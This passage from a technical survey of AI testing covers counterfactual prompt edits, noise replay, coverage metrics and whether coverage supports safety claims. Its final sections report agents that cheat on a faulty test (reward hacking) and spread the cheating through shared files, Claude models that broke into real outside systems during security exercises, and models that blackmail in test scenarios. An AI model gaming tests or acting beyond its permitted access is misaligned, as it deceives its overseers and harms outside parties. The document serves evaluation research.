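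The other two tests measured the maps but not the agent's behaviour. Three explanations of agents in two games are also too few to estimate how often such explanations are wrong.

### Automated experiments on language models

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated these experiments for language models. Their method is called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It looks for the causes of behaviour that arises on its own, whereas most earlier studies planted a known hint in the prompt. An investigation has four steps:

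1. The target model answers a prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. An investigator, usually the model Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. The investigator edits the prompt to test possible causes. The target model answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and a different model applies the fixed question to every answer.
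4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

A full investigation tests about 10 to 15 edits and costs about $1.90, not counting running the target model. A cheaper version, which Karvonen and colleagues used to produce training data, tests 5 to 8 edits with 10 answers per edit and costs about $0.90.

They then turned the experiments into claims that a given edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. They discarded everything in between. These wide margins allow for chance. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the standard error of the difference between two sets of 30 answers is

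$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.13,$$

or 13 percentage points. A change of 15 points could easily be noise, while a change of 50 is almost four standard errors. With 10 answers per set, the standard error is 22 points and the same change is little more than two.

### The misleading parameter names

In one investigation, a user had asked the model Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contains a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds the result down and adds "min". For randomNum(10, 2), multiplying and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma gave the range as if "max" were the upper limit, for example 2 to 9.

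The investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else. The error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. Further edits narrowed down the cause.

| Version of the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| Original names, "max" and "min" | 87% |
| "a" and "b" | 3% |
| "a" and "min" | 17% |
| "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
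| Original names, with a request to find bugs | 43% |
| Original names, without the rest of the script | 93% |

Neither name alone raises the error rate much. Compared with neutral names, "max" adds about 4 percentage points and "min" about 14. Adding these effects predicts an error rate of 21% with both names, and combining the odds predicts 29%. The measured rate was 87%, so on either scale the error comes mainly from using the two names together.

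The rest of the script did not cause the error, which was just as common without it. The effect of asking for bugs is harder to interpret. The investigator rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to seem helpful, although asking for bugs cut the error rate by 44 points. That drop is larger than expected if the idea were false, but smaller than expected if it were true. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of edits as verified, and accept that many of the written explanations are probably partly wrong.

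### Alternatives to running the edit

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read a model's activations could predict the effect of an edit without running it. They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a claim about an edit, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. In some trials it could also use one of three tools. Activation oracles answer questions about the activations, natural-language autoencoders describe them in words, and sparse autoencoders break them down into labelled features.

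The score is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

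No tool helped any of the predictors. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Of the 479 edits that changed behaviour, the natural-language descriptions stated the causal link for only three. A tester who can run the edit doesn't need to predict its effect, so the tools would be most useful where no clean edit exists, such as when deciding whether unspoken evaluation awareness caused a behaviour. This experiment could not test them in those cases.

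A model's own account of its reasons is also a poor substitute for counterfactual tests. In one case from CHIVE, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in models that write down their reasoning before planning a car's path. Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning gave a direction, left or right, in 155 scenes, but its planned path ended on that side in only 71 of them. Another model, AutoVLA, planned a path that matched its written direction in 187 of 202 scenes.

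### The same run with one change

CHIVE compares rates, so it explains why Gemma usually made the error on that prompt. It does not determine whether different names would have prevented the error in one particular answer, because sampled text can change even when the prompt doesn't.

Suppose an email agent deletes a message in 40% of runs and waits for approval in the other 60%. After an edit to the prompt, it waits in 70%. If one original run ended in a deletion, the agent will probably wait when rerun with the edit, but it would probably wait when rerun without the edit too. To isolate the effect of the edit on that run, the tester has to keep the chance events the same.

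A structural causal model makes this idea precise. It writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything else:

$$X_i = f_i(\text{causes of } X_i,\; U_i).$$

To answer a counterfactual question, the tester infers the noise from what happened, changes one variable, and recalculates every variable that depends on it with the same noise.

For a language model, the noise enters when the model picks each token. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, use a standard way of writing this step. Each possible token $v$ has a probability $p_v$ and receives a random number $U_v$ from a fixed distribution, called the Gumbel distribution. The model outputs the token with the highest value of

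$$\ln p_v + U_v.$$

Over many draws, this picks each token with exactly its probability. In the email example, suppose "wait" and "delete" are single tokens and their random numbers were 0.2 and 1.1.

| Chance of waiting | Value for "wait" | Value for "delete" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (original) | −0.31 | 0.18 | delete |
| 70% | −0.16 | −0.10 | delete |
| 80% | −0.02 | −0.51 | wait |

An edit that raised the chance of waiting to 80% would have prevented this deletion, but one that raised it to 70% would not have. The weaker edit would have prevented a quarter of all deletions, since it lowers the deletion rate from 40% to 30%. Estimating this share from fresh reruns with that edit would have given 70%, because the agent waits in 70% of them.

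Replaying the noise requires more than black-box access, because the tester needs the sampler's random numbers. The environment also has noise, which nobody records. Farzaneh and colleagues studied an agent that configures a mobile network base station and then writes a report on the results. They replayed the agent's random numbers and used a simulator to infer the network's hidden conditions from the original measurements. They then estimated what the report would have contained if the user had asked for something else. In 92 of 100 cases, a judge model found their estimate closer to the correct report than two kinds of fresh rerun. They knew the correct report because the "real" network was itself a simulation. The simulator used for inference was a simplified version of that network, so a physical network would be a harder test.

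Even a small change to an agent's input soon leads to a different sequence of events. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a web agent that sometimes tries to use buttons or search boxes that do not exist on the page. They took steps where the agent had made a valid choice and removed that choice from its list of available actions. The agent then tried to use a nonexistent element in only 38% of cases. After a single step, the original and edited runs were no longer comparable, so a counterfactual test on such an agent is clearest for the next action.

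### Meanings instead of tokens

Replaying the noise can also preserve the token an agent chose instead of the meaning of its choice. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, give the example of a text adventure with numbered options. An agent meets a bear in the woods and chooses option 2, to hide. A tester wants to know what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Inferring the noise from the observed token makes "2" more likely in the new scene as well, so the method predicts that a cautious agent will face the lion.

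The same could happen with the email agent. If it deleted message 17 and the tester then adds a message near the top of the mailbox, number 17 may refer to a different message.

Pona and colleagues avoid this by adding a variable for the meaning of the action, such as whether it is cautious. They infer the noise from the observed meaning, work out the likely meaning in the new situation, and choose among the actions that fit it. Suppose the agent in the lion example would normally face the lion with probability 50% and take two cautious options with probabilities 30% and 20%. If the inferred meaning is certain to be "cautious", the method rules out facing the lion and rescales the other two to 60% and 40%. The method needs only samples from the model, so it works with black-box access.

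In a test on short biographies, the researchers altered GPT-2 XL to write about women instead of men and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with the token method and 4% with the meaning method. When they changed a word in the prompts for online comments, the most likely emotion changed in 32% of cases with the token method and 2% with the meaning method.

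These results partly follow from the design, because the method aims to preserve the same feature that the researchers measured. When another model devised the categories, the rates for online comments were 54% and 27%. The tester also has to choose the categories. If the only category is "cautious", hiding from a lion and running from it count as the same action.

### An edit that changes two things

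Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it changes something relevant besides its target. In a game, moving the player also changes its distance to every enemy. In text, any edit that changes the meaning also changes the wording.

A tester who edits a model's written reasoning could mistake a reaction to the new wording for a reaction to the new decision. To control for this, Manalu and colleagues measured how far an edit moved the planned path, then subtracted how far a paraphrase moved it. For the driving model ORION, reversing the written decision moved the path no further than a paraphrase did.

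CHIVE has two related checks. A model flags edits that change more than one thing, which removes about 10% of claims. An agent also redoes each edit from a short description, such as "change the athlete to a musician", to guard against effects that depend on one exact wording. About 90% of claims pass this second check. Neither check guarantees that an edit changes only one thing, since the model may miss an extra change.

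### Two causes that are each enough

Suppose an email agent deletes a message because the user's request and an older note both include an instruction to delete it. If either instruction is removed, the agent still deletes the message because the other remains. Someone who tests one change at a time would conclude that neither instruction mattered.

Aghzal and colleagues found this pattern in their web agent. In half of the steps with a valid choice, the agent had already used the page element it chose, so the element appeared in both the list of available actions and the agent's history. Corrupting the list did not change the choice in those steps, because the agent could still get the element from its history. This was not a black-box test, because they corrupted the model's internal representation of the list, but deleting the list's text would also leave the element in the history.

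The randomNum error, by contrast, needs both names. Renaming "max" lowers the error rate by 70 points, and renaming "min" lowers it by 80. Together the two names account for 83 points, far less than the sum of their separate effects.

Testing two suspected causes in all four combinations of present and absent distinguishes these cases. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of suspected causes: ten form 45 pairs, and removing each pair in 30 runs takes 1,350 runs. Removing pairs would still not reveal the causes of an action that has three, each sufficient on its own.

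### An edit that looks artificial

An edit can also fail because it does not fit its surroundings. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines changes to models' written reasoning in scenarios where they might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or contexts had little effect on how often the models did so. These sentences often seemed out of place, and the model ignored them or quickly returned to its earlier plan. When the model generated the replacement sentence itself, some replacements reduced the rate by up to 100%. A tester who had tried only handwritten edits would have concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered.

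Traces of an edit to an image can reveal what was removed. Manalu and colleagues removed objects that driving models had cited as reasons for their actions. Five people rated three removal methods on a five-point scale, and the researchers used the one with the highest average score, 4.61, compared with 3.40 and 3.65 for the others. They also excluded scenes with visible traces, such as the red glare of tail lights from a removed car. In the remaining scenes, the models stopped mentioning the removed object, though the new path did not always match the new reasoning.

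*Vision* (2026) proposes a filter for language agents that accepts only the smallest changes that keep the meaning of the task and still allow the agent to carry it out. Requiring that the agent can still do the task rules out the text equivalent of an impossible state. However, the filter can be too strict for finding causes because it also requires the task to keep its meaning. For example, to test whether an agent deleted a message because nobody told it to wait for approval, a tester must add that instruction, which changes the task.

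### From one case to others

An edit that passes these checks confirms a cause of one behaviour on one prompt. The Gemma experiments show that the names "max" and "min" caused the error in that script. They cannot be used to estimate how often Gemma misreads functions, because Karvonen and colleagues deliberately looked for unexpected behaviour and kept only the cases with a concrete cause. Requiring a concrete cause was enough to remove between a third and two thirds of the claims.

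The method also works best on common behaviour. If an agent does something harmful in 1% of runs, 30 runs have a 74% chance of containing no example, so a tester could not tell whether an edit had removed the behaviour. CHIVE avoids this problem by considering only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of answers, which excludes most of the failures that would worry someone deploying an agent.

A confirmed cause can still improve later tests by showing testers a factor they hadn't thought to vary. In one CHIVE case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc". That name appeared only once in the prompt, as the default value of a setting in a different tool, and changing the default stopped the behaviour. A tester could now vary default values across many tools and requests to measure how often an agent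 copies them.

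## Coverage metrics and what they predict

When a counterfactual test reveals a new factor, such as a default value that an agent copies, the tester can add it to the list of conditions to test. A coverage metric then measures the share of this list that the tests have exercised. The list can also contain an agent's tools or the units inside a network.

Coverage metrics show which areas are untested. If no test has made an email agent call its delete tool, the tests provide no direct evidence about how it deletes messages. People also use high scores to predict that few failures remain, which requires separate evidence because the score doesn't measure test results or how often each item on the list will occur in use.

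| Metric | What it counts | What the tester must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Grid or scenario coverage | Grid cells or described situations with at least one test | Test settings |
| *t*-way coverage | Combinations of values for every set of *t* factors | Test settings |
| Tool and path coverage | Tools an agent has called and sequences of steps it has taken | The agent's actions |
| Neuron coverage | Units that have exceeded a threshold | The network's activations |

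Measuring neuron coverage requires access to a network's internals, so it is not a black-box method. This section includes it because coverage claims for neural networks began with it.

### Grid cells and driving scenarios

A full grid sweep covers every cell by definition. If a tester instead draws $n$ tests at random, each equally likely to land in any of $M$ cells, the expected coverage is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^n.$$

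The braking benchmark for a simulated car has 10,000 cells, made from 100 intervals of distance and 100 of speed. A thousand random tests would cover about 9.5% of them. With only 10 intervals of each, the same tests would cover more than 99.99% of the 100 larger cells but would provide no more information about the car.

The score also depends on what the list contains. In the earlier example of AIProbe's sampling with seven attributes, the 100 tests cover 100% of a list of single intervals, but only one in a trillion of the items on a list of combinations of intervals.

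Testers of self-driving cars often describe situations in words instead, such as "a pedestrian crosses at night in the rain". One test marks such a scenario as covered, even though the pedestrian could appear at any distance and walk at any speed. The whole braking benchmark fits under the scenario "a stationary vehicle ahead". About 65% of its cells are safe, so one randomly chosen test would probably end without a collision and still give that scenario full coverage.

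### Every pair of conditions in seven tests

*t*-way coverage reduces the number of tests by requiring only combinations of a few factors. Suppose a tester simplifies the twelve factors from the propensity study of language models so that each is either on or off. There are $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations of all twelve, but these seven tests include every combination of values for every pair:

| Test | Factors switched on |
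|---|---|
| 1 | All twelve |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 2, 6, 10, 11, 12 |
| 5 | 3, 7, 10 |
| 6 | 4, 8, 11 |
| 7 | 5, 9, 12 |

Every factor is on in test 1 and in two of the other six tests, and no two factors share the same two. For any pair of factors, this guarantees all four combinations:

- Both are on in test 1.
- Each is on without the other at least once, because their two later tests are not identical.
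- Both are off at least twice, because together they are on in at most four of the six later tests.

The same pattern works for up to 15 factors. Twelve two-valued factors need at least seven tests, since six tests can cover all pairs of at most ten. Factors with more values need more tests. Two factors with eight values each need at least 64, because they have 64 combinations and a test can include only one of them.

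*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approach assumes most failures involve only a few factors, an assumption that comes from conventional software. A failure that needs three conditions can escape tests that cover every pair. Seven tests are too few to include all eight combinations of any three two-valued factors. The tests above include 1,265 of the 1,760 three-factor combinations, or 72%.

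The missing combinations can be important. Factors 1 and 10 are on together only in test 1, where every other factor is on too. If factor 1 is a goal conflict, factor 10 is a threat of replacement and factor 2 is an instruction to avoid misaligned actions, no test includes the conflict and the threat without the instruction. The tests cover the pair, but the instruction could hide a failure that the pair causes.

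A model that samples its answers also needs repeated runs. If a pair of conditions causes a failure in 10% of runs, one run of a test containing that pair has a 90% chance of missing it. Running each of the seven tests 29 times, or 203 runs in all, would give at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure, provided no other factor suppresses it.

### Tools and decision paths

A tester can also count what a tool-using agent did in response to the tests. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes five scores between 0 and 1 as part of a framework for checking whether an update has made an agent worse.

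| Dimension | Score |
|---|---|
| Tools | Tools called, divided by tools available |
| Decision paths | Distinct sequences of actions and tool calls, divided by an estimate of how many exist |
| States | $1 - e^{-n/\lambda}$, where $n$ is the number of distinct states seen and $\lambda$ the number expected for this kind of agent |
| Boundaries | Extreme values tried for the tools' parameters, divided by those listed |
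| Models | Language models tested, divided by those the agent should support |

Nobody knows how many decision paths an open-ended agent could take. One of Bhardwaj's two ways to estimate the total comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If the tests produce $d$ distinct paths, of which $f_1$ appear once and $f_2$ appear twice, the estimate is

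$$d + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

With 40 paths observed, 20 of them once and 10 twice, the estimated total is 60 and coverage is 67%. If another run follows a new path, the estimate rises to about 63 and coverage falls to 65%. Coverage falls even though the tester has explored more of the agent's behaviour, because the new path also raises the estimated number of paths still unseen.

The state score depends even more on the tester's choices. Because the text in a conversation makes the number of states practically unlimited, the tester has to group similar states and choose $\lambda$ from early test runs. An agent that has reached $\lambda$ distinct states scores 63%, and doubling $\lambda$ would reduce that score to 39% without any change in the tests.

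The overall score is the geometric mean of the five:

$$C = (C_1 C_2 C_3 C_4 C_5)^{1/5}.$$

Combining the five scores with a geometric mean penalises an uneven set of tests. If four scores are 1 and the fifth is 0.2 because the tests use only one of five intended models, the geometric mean is 0.72, compared with 0.84 for the ordinary average. If any score is zero, the overall score is zero.

Bhardwaj also proposes that if one set of tests scores at least as high as another on every dimension, it should be expected to find at least as many faults, given "mild regularity conditions", but *AgentAssay* does not show this. The experiment cited in support consists of 5,250 runs with five models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks. The published results include token counts, cost and response time, but no coverage scores or fault counts. In a separate comparison of testing methods,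 every agent passed all its tests, so there were no failures for coverage to predict. Bhardwaj says that experiments with deliberately introduced faults are in preparation.

There is also reason to doubt that tool coverage alone would predict faults. Bhardwaj points out that one trivial call to a tool counts as much as many varied ones. EmailBench gives its agent 46 tools. Calling each tool once on a simple request would give full tool coverage, while a thousand difficult deletion requests that used only the delete tool would score about 2%. If the agent's main fault is deleting the wrong messages, the deletion requests would probably reveal far more failures.

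The list of missing items is still useful. A tester can compile it from stored records without rerunning the agent, then write requests that should lead the agent to use the tools it has never called.

### The origin of neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (Pei and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage as a counterpart to code coverage, which measures how much of a program's code the tests have executed. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with units $N$, it is the share of units whose activation reaches a threshold $t$ on at least one test:

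$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \max_{x \in T} a_n(x) \ge t\}|}{|N|}.$$

Here $a_n(x)$ is the activation of unit $n$ on input $x$. If three of four units reach the threshold at some point during the tests, coverage is 75%.

In ordinary software, tests cannot reveal a fault in a line they never run, so there is a clear reason to run every line. The comparison with neural networks is looser, because a unit below the activation threshold still takes part in the calculation, and a unit above it may contribute to correct answers on some inputs and wrong answers on others.

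Later metrics are finer-grained. One divides the range of values each unit takes on the training data into intervals and counts how many the tests reach. Another, neuron boundary coverage, counts cases where a test pushes a unit outside that range.

Researchers soon questioned whether coverage metrics track errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) summarises 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing. In one of the earliest, Zenan Li and colleagues (2019) found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and misclassification rates on natural inputs. They attributed the success of high-coverage tests mainly to the test generators, which were already searching for inputs that would fool the network. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that pursuing higher coverage could make test inputs less natural.

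A larger test set usually activates more units and finds more errors, so coverage can correlate with errors found only because both grow with the size of the set. Ming Yan and colleagues (2024) therefore compared sets of equal size with different shares of error-causing inputs. That share correlated with surprise coverage, which measures how much an input's activations differ from those on the training data, but not with metrics based on unit activations.

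### Errors and harmless changes

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended these tests to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Its main experiment used Llama-2, BERT and T5, which are old and small by current standards, with at most 7 billion parameters.

The researchers began with 5,000 inputs that the model classified correctly. They then made two sets of altered inputs of the same size:

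- Noise inputs had small changes that left the model's answer correct. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question did not affect the answer.
- Error inputs had similar changes that made the model's answer wrong, such as changing "medicine" to "medicwne".

Adding error inputs to the original set raised most coverage scores. With one method of generating errors, Llama-2's neuron boundary coverage rose from 45% to 67.5%. But noise inputs raised this metric almost as much as error inputs did. For this type of model, the average increase was 21.6 percentage points with noise inputs and 22.1 with error inputs, so the metric responded mainly to unfamiliar text, whether or not the model handled it correctly.

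The other metrics gave a similar result. Ren and colleagues report that error inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than noise. Their text also gives an average of 0.28%, and the individual results they list average about 0.23 percentage points. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so error inputs did tend to add slightly more coverage, but the effect is too small to help a tester tell the two kinds of input apart.

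A coverage score can also reach its maximum while many errors remain. The researchers selected 5,000 inputs that BERT classified correctly. With the threshold at 0.25, these inputs gave a neuron coverage of 100% after rounding. Small changes to the same inputs then produced another 5,000 that the model got wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowered coverage of the original inputs to 83%.

### Measuring variety

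Neuron coverage did better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them. A metric passed if the varied original texts scored highest and a larger set of altered texts scored higher than a smaller one. Of the 33 combinations of metric setting and model, 26 passed.

They also tested whether coverage reflects the balance of categories. One set contained 2,500 texts from a single category, another 5,000 from that category, and a third 2,500 from each of two categories. To pass, the metric had to rank the sets in that order, from lowest to highest, and 30 of the 33 combinations did.

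These results support using coverage to spot a repetitive test set. However, if the texts have category labels, a tester can check the balance of categories more easily by counting the labels than by using the network. Neuron coverage is more useful for unlabelled text where nobody knows which differences matter, but it requires access to the model's activations.

### Coverage as a guide for search

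A tester can use coverage to choose the next input instead of scoring a finished test set. A testing program alters an existing input and runs the model on the altered version. If the new input raises coverage without causing an error, the program keeps it as a starting point for further changes.

Ren and colleagues started with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 altered ones with each method. For the classification tasks, they counted how many caused an error.

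| Method | Inputs that caused an error |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

Strong activation coverage counts only units that exceed the highest value seen on the training data. Using all three metrics produced 456 more errors than random changes did, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, but the results support 4.56.

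Basic neuron coverage added 15 errors. If the inputs were independent, the standard error of the difference between two such counts would be about 52, so a gain of 15 could easily be due to chance.

The practical value of the larger gain depends on how long it takes to achieve. At the random method's success rate, a tester would need about 2,870 more random inputs to find another 456 errors. The combined method took about 265 seconds on the classification tasks, but Ren and colleagues do not report how long random changes took, so it is unclear which method finds more errors in the same time.

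*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of language models, found a larger benefit. It used nine metrics based on attention (the mechanism that relates the words in a text to one another), unit activations and the model's uncertainty. Answers that other models judged untruthful or toxic counted as failures. On LLaMA2-7B, an average of 76% of the coverage-guided tests caused a failure, compared with 57% for the alternative methods. On Vicuna, the averages were 49% and 43%.

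One of those alternatives made the same kinds of changes but kept new inputs at random, which makes it a fair test of whether the guidance helps. The changes are less reliable, because they include deleting and swapping words. Ren and colleagues avoided swaps because swapping words can change a sentence's meaning. Deleting a word from a question may also change its correct answer or leave it without one, and the judge could then wrongly record a failure.

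A search can benefit from a weak signal because it uses the signal thousands of times and runs the model to check each result. A single coverage score at the end of testing has no such check. Xie and colleagues show that coverage can help a tester find failures, but did not test whether a model with a high score has fewer failures left.

### Predicting untested combinations from results

A tester can use test results, as well as the list of what the tests covered, to predict failures in untested conditions. Arif and colleagues do this for classifiers whose inputs undergo several changes at once, such as blurring, brightening and zooming an image.

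Each change has five levels of severity, plus a setting for no change. Three changes therefore have $6^3 = 216$ combinations:

| Changes applied | Combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 15 |
| Two | 75 |
| Three | 125 |

The TestifAI method runs the 91 combinations with at most two changes and uses the results to predict the share of inputs that the classifier will get right under each of the other 125.

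TestifAI trains a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, because changes can interact, as they did in the robot-arm tests. If the changes acted independently, it could instead multiply the success rates for the single changes.

Arif and colleagues tested the method on four image tasks and one language task, in which a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They report an overall error below 7%. Predictions were worse where all three changes were severe, with errors of up to 10.9 percentage points across that group of combinations. Over 90% of individual predictions were within 10 points of the true value, but this figure includes the 91 combinations used for training, so as many as one in six predictions for the untested combinations may have been off by more than 10 points.

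With four changes there are 1,296 combinations, of which 171 involve at most two changes. Predictions from those 171 were about as accurate as in the three-change experiments, and more accurate than predictions from 171 randomly chosen combinations.

This is some evidence that the few-factor assumption holds for the average accuracy of neural networks, but weaker evidence that it holds for individual faults. If three conditions together cause an error on one image in a thousand, accuracy changes by 0.1 percentage points, far less than TestifAI's prediction error. The experiments also used classifiers that give one answer per input. An agent's early mistake can change what it sees afterwards, so its results may be harder to predict from simpler tests.

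For each of the five classifiers, the tests covered every pair of severity levels for the chosen changes, so all five had the same pairwise coverage. Their accuracy under those changes still differed widely, and TestifAI could predict the differences only because it used the classifiers' right and wrong answers.

Some combinations may also be too distorted to make a useful test. If blur and contrast make an image unrecognisable, a wrong answer is weak evidence of how the classifier will perform in use. Adding up the severity levels does not reliably identify these cases. In one example, two altered versions of a picture had the same total severity, but one was probably still a valid test while the other was not. Arif and colleagues therefore suggest also predicting input quality and leaving out combinations below a threshold chosen by someone who knows the application.

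TestifAI's predictions can still be wrong when three or more changes together have an effect that does not appear in any pair. Running some three-change combinations improved the predictions, but the method cannot yet identify which combinations most need testing.

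## The argument from coverage to safety, premise by premise

A developer who reports high coverage and no failures usually wants to conclude that the system is safe to use. Suppose a tester has listed the relevant factors, divided their combinations into cells, and seen the system pass in every cell. To conclude that failures in use will be rare, the tester needs six premises:

1. The list holds every condition that matters for failure.
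2. Behaviour is uniform within a cell.
3. The tester ran each cell often enough.
4. The judge recognises failures.
5. The system acts in tests as it does in use.
6. Conditions stay as they were during the tests.

The first two premises date from 1975, when Goodenough and Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* that tests can show the absence of errors in an ordinary program if the rule for choosing them meets two conditions. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) restates these conditions. A rule, such as "at least one test in every cell", is *valid* if, for every error in the program, some set of tests that follows the rule reveals it. It is *reliable* if all sets that follow the rule give the same verdict. Suppose one such set passes but the program contains an error. Validity implies that another set would fail, but reliability implies that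 every set must pass, so the program cannot contain an error.

Researchers soon showed that no computable rule meets both conditions, and noticed that every rule meets at least one of them for any given program. If no set that follows the rule can reveal an error, all the sets pass, and the rule is reliable. Consistent results from repeated testing are therefore weak evidence of safety, because a list that omits the dangerous condition can also give consistent results.

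### Does the list hold every condition that matters?

ACAS Xu takes only seven numbers as input, so a list of those seven includes everything that can directly affect its advisories. Weather or a pilot's mistake can change an advisory only by changing one of the numbers.

Any text a language agent reads can affect its behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave AI agents programming problems that came with a faulty test. The test expected a wrong answer for one input, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that input.

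When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and gave each team a shared file of the code its members had submitted in the previous round. The file labelled code "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating code labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of that gap could exist because accepted cheats tend to appear first on problems where cheating is easy. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the file contained, and the effect was still large.

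| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 7% for lone agents also came from gpt-5.6-luna, so 44% is high for a file with no cheats in it. The likely cause is a sentence in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Lone agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents that had an empty file and did not receive it.

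A tester could have varied the difficulty, length and subject of the problems, covered every combination, and reported a cheating rate of about 7%. The results would not have suggested that a teammate's file or a sentence about acceptance mattered. The list of factors to vary also has to suit the model, because Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the size of the effect in other kinds of work is unknown.

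Anthropic found a gap in its own list through real incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret on a fictional company's computer. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems.

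Even a tester who anticipated such a situation might have varied the wrong factor. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. Anthropic replayed parts of the session with small changes. With added evidence that the company was real, the model still acted against it in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without that evidence. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's behavior depended on whether it had permission, and a tester who varied only the realism of the target would have missed this.

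The best reply is that no branch of engineering has a complete list of conditions, and testers can keep extending theirs. Anthropic has added misconfigured exercises of this kind to its pre-release tests. But extending the list gives no estimate of how many conditions are still missing, and Anthropic expects that other gaps remain. A developer can also restrict the system to fit the list, for example by having an agent work alone, without shared files, so that it won't see a teammate's cheat.

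### Is behaviour uniform within a cell?

Rounding the inputs to a collision avoidance network makes this premise true, because every encounter in a cell then produces the same input and therefore the same advisory.

A cell for a language agent is usually a description that fits many different texts, and small differences between those texts can have large effects. For example, renaming two parameters cut Gemma's error rate from 87% to 3%. Anthropic found another example when it replayed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. It inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the harmful action.

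| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A tester using the yes-or-no factor "the user has stated the scope" would put the first four rows in one cell. If every test placed the reminder last, the model would continue in 10% of test runs, but it would continue in 60% of runs in real use if three turns usually pass after the reminder.

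Vaid's experiments contain a similar case, in which an honest teammate posted the same warning about the faulty test in two conditions. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the file showed a teammate's cheat without a label, and 82% cheated when it labelled the cheat as accepted.

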